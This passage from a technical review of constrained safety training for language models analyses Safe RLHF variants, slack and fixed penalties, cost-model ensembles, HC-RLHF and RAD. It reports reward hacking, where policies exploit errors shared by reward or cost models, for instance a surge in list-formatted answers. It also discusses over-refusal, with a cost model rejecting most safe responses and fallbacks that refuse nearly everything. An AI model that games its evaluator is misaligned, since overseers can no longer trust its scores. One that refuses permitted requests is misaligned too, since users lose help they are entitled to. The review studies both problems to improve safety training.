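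A quadratic penalty is close to zero for small violations. At $\gamma=1$, an excess of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.005 points, compared with 0.1 under a linear penalty with weight 1. This tolerance helps with small scoring errors near the threshold, but it applies equally to small amounts of real harm. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) note in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* that a linear penalty can reproduce the constrained solution exactly at a finite weight, while a quadratic one generally does so only as the weight goes to infinity.

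In the earlier pair of answers, the harmful one has a cost of 3 and earns 3 more points of reward than the safe one. Suppose the safe one has a cost of 0, the limit applies to the average cost at the prompt, and there is no KL penalty. If the policy gives the harmful answer with probability $p$, it gains $3p$ in reward and exceeds the limit by $3p$. A linear penalty with a coefficient above 1 again rules out the harmful answer, but under the quadratic penalty the optimal policy still gives it with probability $p=1/(3\gamma)$, which is 33% at $\gamma=1$ and 3.3% at $\gamma=10$.

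In the title of Wiedemann and colleagues, "slack" means something different, the room to spare inside a limit. They fitted never-decreasing curves to noisy data. A linear penalty stops acting once the curve satisfies the constraint, and later training can push the curve back into violation. Small violations remained in 98 of 100 runs. When a second network supplied a target slope on the permitted side of the limit, none of 100 runs ended with a violation. A similar target might keep a language model's responses from clustering just below the threshold, but fitting a curve is much simpler than safety training.

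### One prompt at different prices

In this example, a prompt has only two responses and a cost limit of zero. A cautious answer has a cost of 2 and a reward of 5, while a detailed answer has a cost of 5 and a reward of 8. The strict limit rules out both. With a linear penalty of $M$ per unit of slack, their values are $5-2M$ and $8-5M$. The last column adds a fallback answer with a reward of 0 that needs no slack.

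| Price $M$ | Cautious answer | Detailed answer | Best of the two | Best with the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | Detailed | Detailed |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Tie | Tie |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 3 | −1 | −7 | Cautious | Fallback |

The detailed answer is best when the penalty weight is below 1, the cautious answer is best between 1 and 2.5, and the fallback is best above 2.5. Under the quadratic penalty, the detailed answer has value $8-12.5\gamma$ and the cautious answer has value $5-2\gamma$, so the best choice changes from detailed to cautious at $\gamma\approx0.29$ and from cautious to the fallback again at 2.5.

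A KL penalty makes the change gradual. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the policy without a fallback still gives the cautious answer 18% of the time at $M=0.5$.

The right penalty weight depends on the true costs. If the scores are correct, both answers are harmful and the fallback should win, which requires a weight above 2.5. If a prompt offset of +7 has inflated both scores, the true costs are −5 and −2, so both answers are harmless. The more useful one should then win, which requires a weight below 1, so no single weight gives the right result in both cases.

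### Resilient constrained learning

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let training decide which limits to relax. The trainer specifies a price function, $h(u)$, that gets steeper as the slack grows. Training relaxes each limit until a little more slack would cost exactly as much as it gains:

$$h'(u_i)=\lambda_i .$$

The multiplier $\lambda_i$ appears here because it measures how much the objective would improve if limit $i$ were slightly looser. With the quadratic penalty, the rule raises limit $i$ by $u_i=\lambda_i/\gamma$. If $\gamma=2$ and two prompts have multipliers of 0.5 and 4, their limits rise by 0.25 and 2.

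One of their experiments used federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The constraints required the model to perform about equally well for every participant. Participants with more data from rare classes, which are harder to learn, received larger relaxations. This is sensible when scarce data make a limit hard to meet.

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extended the idea to reinforcement learning. The closest test on language models is *Feasible Learning* (Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues, 2025), which required the training loss on every example to stay below a limit and, in one version, gave each example its own slack, penalized quadratically. Across experiments that included training a language model on preference pairs, the approach improved results on the worst examples with little effect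 on average performance.

The slack in that work applied to the training loss, which measures how well the model has learned an example. No published experiment appears to have given each prompt its own slack on the harm score from a learned cost model, so the case for doing this rests on theory and on results from other problems.

### A fixed penalty and its guarantee

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty and proves a guarantee for it. Let $J_R$ be the policy's expected reward and $J_C$ its expected cost. The method maximises

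$$J_R-\lambda\max\{J_C-d,\,0\}$$

with $\lambda$ held constant. The theorem assumes that rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. If $\lambda\ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, it states that the best policy for this objective has an expected cost of at most $d+\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit.

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the expected cost exceeds $d$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The objective would then be below $R_{\max}-\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at most zero, while a policy that meets the limit would score at least zero. This last claim holds only if that policy's expected reward is not negative, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose the only policy that meets the limit has a reward of $-R_{\max}$, and another has a reward of $+R_{\max}$ but exceeds the limit by $1.5\varepsilon$. At $\lambda=R_{\max}/\varepsilon$,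 the second policy scores $-0.5R_{\max}$, which is higher than the first policy's $-R_{\max}$, although its excess is larger than the theorem allows.

The correct condition for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ is

$$\lambda\ge\frac{2R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}.$$

A KL penalty raises the required $\lambda$ further. If some policy that meets the limit has KL divergence $K$ from the reference model, $\lambda\ge(2R_{\max}+\beta K)/\varepsilon$ is enough.

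The theorem also presupposes that some policy meets the limit. Without one, the same comparison still gives a useful result. If $v$ is the smallest excess that any policy can achieve, the best policy under the fixed penalty has an excess of at most

$$v+\frac{2R_{\max}}{\lambda},$$

leaving the KL penalty aside. The objective remains well defined, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the policy closer to the least harmful option, as judged by the cost model.

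In practice, the guarantee gives little information about the trained model. The cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and the main experiments use $\lambda=20$. If rewards range from −10 to 10, the corrected bound then allows an excess of 1, which is the whole range of the cost. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 would require $\lambda=400$. The paper acknowledges that it chooses a moderate $\lambda$ by experiment and does not use $R_{\max}$.

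In those experiments, many answers to jailbreak prompts still scored as unsafe when $\lambda$ varied between 3 and 10. With $\lambda$ fixed at 30, every answer scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

A separate experiment on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 jailbreak prompts, varied the cost model and the training objective independently. Human evaluators judged the responses:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
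|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and by 20.5 with the new one. The four models ranked in the same order under WildGuard, the open safety classifier. These results suggest that stronger enforcement helps more when the cost model is accurate. They are weaker evidence that fixing $\lambda$ itself helped, because the comparison may have changed the size of the penalty as well as its form.

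### Is enforcement on every response brittle?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies its fixed penalty to the average cost of a training batch, so safe responses can still offset harmful ones. The paper argues that limiting the cost of every sample would impose a worst-case constraint over all possible responses and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization."

Training on only the single worst score makes the penalty sensitive to cost-model errors. Suppose 1,000 responses all have a true cost of −3, and the cost model's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about +0.24 on average, so training would focus on a false alarm even though every response is safe. If one response were wrongly scored +20, that score would determine the whole penalty.

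Strict enforcement can avoid using the maximum. Peng and colleagues express the limit on every response through the mean rectified cost. In the same example, that mean is only 0.0004, and a single score of +20 raises it by 0.02. In their work on language models, Hounie and colleagues instead use a separate multiplier for each example.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* itself penalises each response separately when selecting among several candidates at generation time. It notes that the average excess is never smaller than the excess of the average, so penalising each response is more cautious than penalising the average. Its objection is therefore to a particular way of training on individual responses, and using the mean rectified cost largely addresses it.

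A milder form of brittleness remains, because a single false rejection pushes the mean cost above a limit of exactly zero. A small positive limit solves that problem, but a few prompts can use up the whole allowance. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 0.01, two responses could each have a cost of 5.

### Allowing a fixed share of violations

Another option is to limit how often responses exceed the threshold:

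$$\Pr\big(C(x,y)>d\big)\le\delta .$$

A quota of this kind counts every violation once, so an extreme scoring error does no more damage than a slight one. It also treats a response slightly over the threshold the same as a very dangerous one. A limit on the mean rectified cost handles severity better, because a mean of at most 0.01 guarantees that no more than 1% of responses exceed the threshold by one point or more.

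A quota is also hard to set. Suppose a trainer allows 20 violations among 1,000 prompts, with one response to each. If 30 prompts are infeasible according to the cost model, no policy can meet the quota. If only 10 are infeasible, they produce 10 violations under any policy, and the policy can commit the other 10 on whichever prompts increase reward the most. Those prompts may well be dangerous requests that it could have refused. The quota works as intended only if it matches the number of infeasible prompts, which the trainer does not know.

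Applying the quota to each prompt separately would stop the policy from concentrating its violations on the most rewarding requests. It would not help with infeasible prompts, where every response violates the constraint.

### Abstaining and fixed refusals

A system can also return nothing when no candidate passes, as in the best-of-N procedure that Wachi and colleagues analyse. This is easy at generation time but not during training, because the policy must assign its probability to some response. To the user, an empty reply is much like a refusal without an explanation.

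A fixed refusal gives the user more information. People write a short text, check it once and exempt it from scoring. The system returns this text whenever no other answer passes. Every prompt then has a permitted answer, and neither a prompt offset nor a word such as "dangerous" can make the cost model block the refusal.

Bringing the exempt text into training is harder. A trainer could assign it a cost of −1 on every prompt, which would satisfy Slater's condition for a limit on average cost, but the limit on rectified cost could still be met only with equality. The policy would also have to learn that exact wording, because the cost model would continue to score every other refusal. If the reference model gives the text one time in a million, always giving it incurs a KL penalty of $\beta\log(10^6)$, or about $13.8\beta$.

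The main drawback of a fixed refusal is lost helpfulness, which depends on how often the cost model is wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled responses from Safe RLHF's own test data. The model rejected all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. A system that drew one response per prompt and refused whenever the model rejected it would have replaced those 422 safe responses with refusals. The replacement cost model, trained on the same data, rejected only 22 safe responses and accepted 8 unsafe ones.

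The first result implies an accuracy of 57.8%, far below the 85.83% that Dai and colleagues reported for their cost model, so the test may have used another version or cut-off. It still shows that a fallback can hide a poor cost model, because the system would look very safe by refusing almost everything.

A refusal can also be the wrong fallback. A parent whose child has swallowed tablets needs a referral to emergency services, so a system should have more than one fixed answer. Choosing between them requires another classifier, which will also make mistakes. But confusing a refusal with a referral usually does less harm than giving a dangerous answer.

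### What LARA does when no candidate passes

LARA returns the candidate that maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The published algorithm does not check whether the selected response meets a limit and has no fallback answer, so it returns a harmful response if every candidate is harmful.

It also does not necessarily return the least harmful answer. At $\lambda=0.6$, the calibrated value for Llama-3.2-3B, the cautious answer in the earlier example scores $5-1.2=3.8$ and the detailed answer scores $8-3=5$, so it returns the detailed answer despite the higher cost. At $\lambda=2$, the value for the Qwen model, it would return the cautious answer. The calibration sets $\lambda$ from average results over 2,000 prompts, and $\lambda$ stays the same however bad the candidates for a particular prompt are.

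This is consistent with the method's stated aim of limiting expected cost. A developer who wanted a per-prompt limit could add a final check that returns a fixed refusal if the selected response fails, but the check would need a cost model with a meaningful zero point. The paper describes training its cost model with the standard comparison objective, which does not determine the offset for each prompt.

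The limits in those experiments, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, reflect this because they were chosen according to each starting model's average cost. Such limits can work for a trade-off between averages, but they can't identify which individual responses are harmful.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* selects candidates by rectified cost instead, so a large enough $\lambda$ always favours those with the smallest excess. Its guarantee requires at least one candidate to pass, and it has no fallback either. In a test with 10 candidates for each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF. These totals do not show what happened on prompts where every candidate failed.

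### Does slack let harmful answers through?

The main objection to slack is that it depends on the score and the reward, and neither indicates whether the score is wrong. A trainer who adds slack to correct false rejections also admits harmful responses with similar scores.

In four examples from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, safe and unsafe responses received similar scores. The Safe RLHF cost model gave 0.682, 0.700 and 0.800 to three responses that human reviewers considered safe, including an answer about picking a lock. It gave 0.839 to one they considered unsafe, about smuggling information past surveillance in a dystopian story. The lowest limit that admits all three safe responses is 0.800, only 0.039 below the unsafe response's score. These examples were chosen to illustrate the cost model's faults, so they do not show how often safe and unsafe scores are this close.

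Resilient learning could make the problem worse, because it gives the most slack where a limit reduces reward the most. Suppose two prompts each have a refusal with a score of 0 and a fuller answer with a score of 1. On the first prompt, the fuller answer is harmless, so its score is wrong, and it earns 1 more point of reward than the refusal. On the second, the fuller answer is harmful, so its score is correct, and it earns 4 more points. Under a quadratic penalty on slack with $\gamma=4$, the best policy gives the harmless answer 25% of the time and the harmful one every time.

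A reward model trained only on helpfulness could easily produce this pattern. A limit that substantially worsened the training objective was a sign of scarce data in federated learning, but in safety training it may simply mean that the harmful answer gets a high reward.

Slack can also cause harm on feasible prompts. In the earlier example with three responses, the careful partial answer met the constraint and had a reward of 3, while the harmful answer had a cost of 3 and a reward of 6. With any linear penalty below 1 per unit of slack, the policy would use slack to give the harmful answer even though a good permitted one was available.

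A high slack penalty avoids this but removes most of the benefit. On a falsely infeasible prompt, it leads the policy to the lowest-scoring response, usually a refusal, which a fixed fallback could provide more reliably. The main remaining benefit is that the multiplier stops growing, so infeasible prompts do less damage to training on other prompts.

Whether a lower price is worthwhile depends on how many of the failing prompts are falsely infeasible. Let that share be $f$. Suppose slack produces a harmless answer on those prompts, with a benefit of $g$ over a refusal, and a harmful answer on the rest, with a loss of $h$. Slack is better than the fallback only if

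$$f\,g>(1-f)\,h .$$

If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a useful one is good, $f$ has to be above 91%. A cost model as strict as the one in the 1,000-response test might meet that condition on ordinary prompts, but probably not on a set of deliberate attacks. People would have to review a sample of the failing prompts to find out.

Slack is easier to defend when it depends on evidence of an error rather than on reward. Comparing the score of one fixed refusal across prompts can provide that evidence. If a prompt's estimated offset is about 7 points, the trainer can raise that prompt's limit by 7. In the example where an offset of +7 gave scores of 1, 5 and 10, the refusal and the partial answer would then pass, and the harmful answer would still fail by 3 points. The correction would admit the harmful answer only if it overestimated the offset by at least 3 points, or if the cost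 model had also underestimated that answer's harm relative to the refusal.

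## Costs that allow for uncertainty

Slack loosens a limit where the cost model may have overestimated harm, while a pessimistic cost guards against underestimated harm. The pessimistic cost is the model's score raised in proportion to its uncertainty, so a response passes only if its original score is far enough below the threshold to allow for a likely error. This works to the extent that the measured uncertainty reflects the cost model's actual errors, and the measurement misses some errors entirely.

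### Where the uncertainty comes from

Part of the uncertainty comes from estimating a policy's average cost from a finite sample of responses. If individual costs have a standard deviation of 10, the average of 4,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.16. Scoring more responses reduces this error and needs no new human labels.

Limited training data causes a different kind of uncertainty. The cost model was trained on one set of human judgements, and training on another set of the same size would have produced somewhat different scores. Scoring more responses doesn't reduce this uncertainty, but a trainer can estimate it by training several cost models and comparing their scores.

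Systematic error is harder to detect. Suppose annotators tend to approve answers that open with a refusal and then supply the requested content. Every cost model trained on their labels will learn to approve such answers, and the models will agree with one another. If $C_j$ is the score from model $j$, then

$$C_j(x,y)=C^*(x,y)+s(x,y)+u_j(x,y),$$

where $s$ is the error that all the models share and $u_j$ is the error specific to model $j$. Comparing the models gives information about $u_j$ but none about $s$.

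### The pessimistic cost

A group of models that score the same response is called an ensemble. Let $\hat\mu(x,y)$ be the mean of its members' scores and $\hat\sigma(x,y)$ their standard deviation. The pessimistic cost is

$$C_k(x,y)=\hat\mu(x,y)+k\,\hat\sigma(x,y),$$

and a larger $k$ is more cautious. Suppose five cost models give one response scores of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, and another response scores between −2.2 and −1.8. Both have a mean of −2. With $k=2$, the first has a pessimistic cost of about +1.2 and fails, while the second stays below −1.6 and passes.

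The idea comes from work on reward models, where pessimism lowers the score instead of raising it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes pessimism as assigning a lower effective reward when the reward model is uncertain, and proposes a model that predicts a distribution of rewards in place of an ensemble. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds the uncertainty of the reward into policy training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a stricter version that takes the lowest reward in an ensemble, which for costs would mean taking the highest score.

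How much a given $k$ protects depends on how much error the members share. Suppose five members have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 and no shared error. The error in their mean then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.45. With $k=2$ the allowance is about 2, more than four times as large, so the true cost almost never exceeds the pessimistic cost. If the members also share an error with a standard deviation of 2, their scores are no more spread out, so the allowance is still about 2. But the error in the mean now has a standard deviation of 2.05, and the true cost exceeds the pessimistic cost about 16% of the time.

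### When the members share a mistake

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an early large test of ensembles, shows both their benefit and this weakness. The team trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on data like their training data, but their scores differed much more on responses from a policy optimised against one of them.

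Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, especially when their members came from different initial training runs. On a summarisation task, summaries selected using a single reward model scored higher than the starting model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their initial training and 90% for one whose members did not. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean of the members' scores added little, and the mean alone usually performed best or close to it.

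Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that no ensemble prevented. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%, because every member of the ensemble gave lists a high score. They argue that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can make the same mistake. Optimisation moves a policy towards responses far from that data.

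Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the problem in mathematical terms. If $J$ members each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in the mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

This equals the variance for $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent members. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. The true equivalent may be somewhat higher, because the test measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all the members share.

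They also prove that no calculation based only on the members' scores can detect a shared error that varies between responses. If a response's true quality is raised by some amount and the shared error is lowered by the same amount, the scores don't change. Likewise, if five cost models all score an answer close to −2, its true cost may be −2, or it may be +3 with a shared error of −5. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

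Searching through many responses makes the remaining error matter more. If the error in the mean has a variance of $v$ and normal-like tails, the largest error among $K$ responses is on average at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

This limits the underestimate for whichever response a system selects, apart from any prompt offset. With 256 responses and $\sigma=1$, the limit is 3.3 for a single cost model, 1.7 for four models with independent errors, and 2.7 for four models equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. An allowance large enough for a single response may therefore be too small for one selected from many.

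Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five models on 120 mathematics problems, choosing one of 32 answers to each. The selected answer was correct 10.0% of the time with the plain mean and 10.8% with a penalty for uncertainty, a difference well within sampling error. The full ensemble outperformed single models by 2.8 percentage points on average. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test had little power. The test also concerns ranking, where a penalty matters only if it changes which answer comes first, whereas under a per-prompt limit it can change which responses are allowed.

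*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference policy during training on fixed data made reward hacking worse when the model later trained on its own responses. This technique differs from a pessimistic cost, but the result shows that caution in early training can leave a policy more exposed to an evaluator's errors later.

### Ensembles and prompt offsets

A cost-model ensemble has another problem when its members learn only from comparisons between responses, because these comparisons don't determine the prompt offset. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the members learn different offsets, the minimum or median of the ensemble is meaningless. They added a small penalty that pulled the scores for each pair towards zero.

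Suppose one cost model scores a refusal at −6, a careful partial answer at −2 and a harmful answer at +3, while another scores them at 1, 5 and 10. The differences between responses are the same under both models, but the second model scores every response 7 points higher. Taking the higher score for each response rejects all three, so a difference in the prompt offset alone makes the prompt infeasible.

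Correcting each model's offset with a fixed refusal removes this disagreement, because the three responses are 0, 4 and 9 points above the refusal in both models. If people have judged the refusal's true cost, the correction also removes any offset that all the models share, which can't be detected from the spread of their estimates.

### When pessimism rejects every answer

Raising scores can only shrink the accepted set. A prompt that is infeasible under the mean score stays infeasible under the pessimistic cost, and some feasible prompts become infeasible too. Take a refusal with a mean cost of −1 and let $k=2$. At a standard deviation of 0.4 its pessimistic cost is −0.2 and it passes. At 0.6 the cost is +0.2 and it fails, although the best estimate of its harm hasn't changed. In general, a response passes only if

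$$\hat\sigma(x,y)\le\frac{-\hat\mu(x,y)}{k}.$$

A refusal with a mean of −6 would fail only if the standard deviation exceeded 3. The conflict is therefore most serious when refusals score close to the threshold and the members disagree about the prompt itself, which raises $\hat\sigma$ for every response. This is likely for unusual prompts, where a useful answer may matter most.

When every response fails the constraint, a high multiplier favours the one with the lowest pessimistic cost, which may not have the lowest mean cost. Suppose the parent whose child has swallowed tablets could get either a stock refusal, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, or a referral to emergency services, with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Their pessimistic costs are +0.2 and +0.5. Training would favour the refusal because the cost models were trained on many refusals and give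 them similar scores, even though the referral's lower mean cost indicates that it is safer.

A fixed safety margin is simpler. It adds the same amount to every score, which is equivalent to lowering the threshold. The table compares a margin of 1 with a pessimistic cost at $k=2$. Both harmful answers have a true cost of +3.

| Response | Mean | Standard deviation | Pessimistic cost | Score with fixed margin |
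|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, familiar prompt | −1 | 0.4 | −0.2, passes | 0, passes |
| Refusal, unfamiliar prompt | −1 | 0.6 | +0.2, fails | 0, passes |
| Harmful answer, members disagree | −1.5 | 2 | +2.5, fails | −0.5, passes |
| Harmful answer, members agree | −1.5 | 0.2 | −1.1, passes | −0.5, passes |

The pessimistic cost rejects the harmful answer on which the ensemble members disagree, but also rejects a harmless refusal. Neither method rejects the harmful answer on which the members agree. A margin of 2 would reject both harmful answers but also both refusals.

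If every response had the same standard deviation, the two methods would be identical. An ensemble is therefore worth using only if a large spread predicts a large error, and the evidence is discouraging. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, which found that the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. The members of those ensembles had the same initial training, so more varied ensembles might do better.

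A trainer can test this on responses that people have labelled. To compare the two methods fairly, the trainer sets $k$ and the fixed margin so that both accept the same share of harmless responses, then counts how many harmful ones each accepts. If the counts are similar, the fixed margin is preferable because it needs only one cost model.

### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), a method that deals with the uncertainty from finite sampling. HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts for a final test, trains a policy on the rest, and returns the policy only if it passes the test.

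During training, the policy must satisfy a tightened limit on average cost:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}[C(x,y)]+K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb S}[C(x,y)]\le\tau .$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is the average cost of the sampled responses and $\hat{\mathbb S}$ is their standard deviation. The formula resembles the pessimistic cost, but $\hat{\mathbb S}$ measures how much costs vary between responses, not how uncertain the cost model is about any one of them. The multiplier on it is

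$$K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,n-1}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of test prompts, $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, a standard tool for estimating averages from samples. The factors 4 and 2 make training stricter than the final test. They allow for the fact that training checks the same data many times and may find a policy that does well on it by luck.

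For the final test, the policy answers the $n$ prompts that training did not use. It passes if

$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,n-1}\frac{S}{\sqrt n}\le\tau,$$

where $\bar C$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs. Otherwise the procedure reports "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the original model.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1, batches contain 128 responses, the test has 4,000 prompts and the costs have a standard deviation of 10. With a threshold of zero, the average cost must be about −5 or lower in training and about −0.2 or lower in the test. A policy with uneven safety can therefore fail the training rule but pass the test. If half the responses cost −10 and half cost +5, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. Adding the allowance for uncertainty to the average gives about +1.2 in training, which is above the threshold, and −2.3 in the test, which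 is below it.

#### What the guarantee covers

The theorem states that

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb E[C(x,y)]\le\tau\big)\ge1-\delta,$$

with "No Solution Found" counting as a success. The cost in the formula is the learned cost, and the average covers all prompts. The guarantee therefore says nothing about true harm, and a policy can satisfy it while giving harmful answers to particular prompts.

HC-RLHF's cost model further weakens the link to true harm because a score of zero does not correspond to a fixed level of harm. Safe RLHF uses safe/unsafe labels to place the zero point, but HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well and could make a passing policy fail.

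The guarantee also applies to the whole procedure, not to each policy it returns. If training always produced unsafe policies, the test would pass up to 10% of them, and every returned policy would be unsafe. A developer who keeps retraining until a policy passes loses the protection. With ten unsafe policies, each tested on new prompts at a 10% risk, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%. The theorem assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. It also assumes that the average test cost is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 prompts.

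Applying the same test to each prompt separately would require many responses. To keep the overall risk at 10% across 4,000 prompts, a simple correction allows a risk of 0.0025% for each. If the costs of responses to one prompt had a standard deviation of 10, estimating their average to within 1 point would take about 1,650 responses, or 6.6 million across all prompts. Even then, the test would cover only the average learned cost at each prompt, not the cost of every response.

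#### Results on three models

The study used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B but measured a failure rate only for Qwen2-1.5B. In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts each, the procedure never returned a policy whose average learned cost was above zero. If the trials had been independent, no failures in 30 would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. However, the trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every trained policy passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one.

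A single trial with Llama3.2-3B tested HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF at five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. These results fit the idea that Safe RLHF needs some margin to meet a demanding threshold. The trial did not include Safe RLHF with a fixed margin, such as training to a limit of −11 to meet −9, so it can't show whether the statistical adjustment is better than a fixed margin.

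The tighter limit caused no measured loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts:

| Model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The tighter limit probably didn't cause the gain in helpfulness. At the same threshold, it allows fewer policies than the original limit, so the best available reward cannot be higher. HC-RLHF also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, which may have optimised the policy better. The comparison shows that a policy can meet a tighter average limit and still be helpful, but it doesn't measure how much the limit itself reduces helpfulness.

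### RAD

Chittepu and colleagues followed HC-RLHF with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD compares quantiles, the values below which given shares of the costs fall. Here, a policy's cost distribution dominates the reference model's if its cost is at least as low at every quantile. For example, both the policy's median cost and the cost that only one in ten of its responses exceeds must be no higher than the reference model's.

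Exact dominance is hard to train for, so RAD measures the total improvement across the quantiles where the policy is better:

$$L=\int_0^1\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)^+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa .$$

$Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\theta(q)$ are the costs at quantile $q$ for the reference model and the policy, and the experiments set the required improvement $\kappa$ to 10. The formula ignores quantiles where the policy is worse. Suppose half the reference model's responses cost −5 and half cost +5, while half the policy's cost −30 and half cost +10. The improvement in the lower half contributes 12.5, so the policy meets the constraint even though its harmful responses are worse.

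RAD can give more weight to high costs, which makes this less likely. With a weight of $w(q)$ at each quantile, let $\rho_w$ be the weighted average cost and $L_w$ the weighted improvement. The theory then gives

$$\rho_w(\text{policy})\le\rho_w(\text{reference})-\kappa+V_w,$$

where $V_w$ is the weighted total by which the policy is worse. The full improvement of $\kappa$ therefore follows only if $V_w$ is zero. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and say that $V_w$ typically approaches zero near the end of training.

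Even full dominance would not protect individual prompts. Suppose the reference model's answers to two prompts have costs of −4 and +6, and the new policy's answers have costs of +5 and −5. Sorted from lowest to highest, the costs have fallen from −4 and +6 to −5 and +5, so the new distribution dominates, but the answer to the first prompt has gone from safe to harmful. The guarantee is also relative to the reference model, which may be unsafe. And because it concerns learned costs, a false acceptance counts as a low cost and improves the distribution.

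The experiments compared seven weightings, each used to train Qwen2.5-3B three times, with Safe RLHF at a threshold of −10. The shares of safe responses come from the cost model used in training. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training. The rest of those comparisons were ties.

| Weighting of costs | Scored as safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful | Reward compared with Safe RLHF |
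|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | Similar |
| Near the 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% | Lower |
| Highest tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | Lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% | Lower |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% | Similar |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | Similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | Similar |

The last four weightings increase steadily with cost. Safe RLHF's share of safe responses was 93% and the starting model's was 55%, so two of the seven versions did slightly worse than Safe RLHF on the cost model's scores. The power and exponential weightings look best. About half of their comparisons with Safe RLHF were ties, and in the rest the judge rated them less harmful more often than more harmful. Their reward was similar to Safe RLHF's. Weighting only the highest tenth of costs gave the largest share of safe responses but reduced reward,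 which is the clearest measured loss of helpfulness from greater caution in these studies. That version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, even though it lowered the highest costs.

As with HC-RLHF, the comparison changed both the reinforcement learning algorithm and the constraint. It is also unclear what "safe" means, because the starting model's average cost was about zero under a cost model that learned only from comparisons. A score below zero may mean little more than that a response is safer than the starting model's typical response.

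### Conformal calibration

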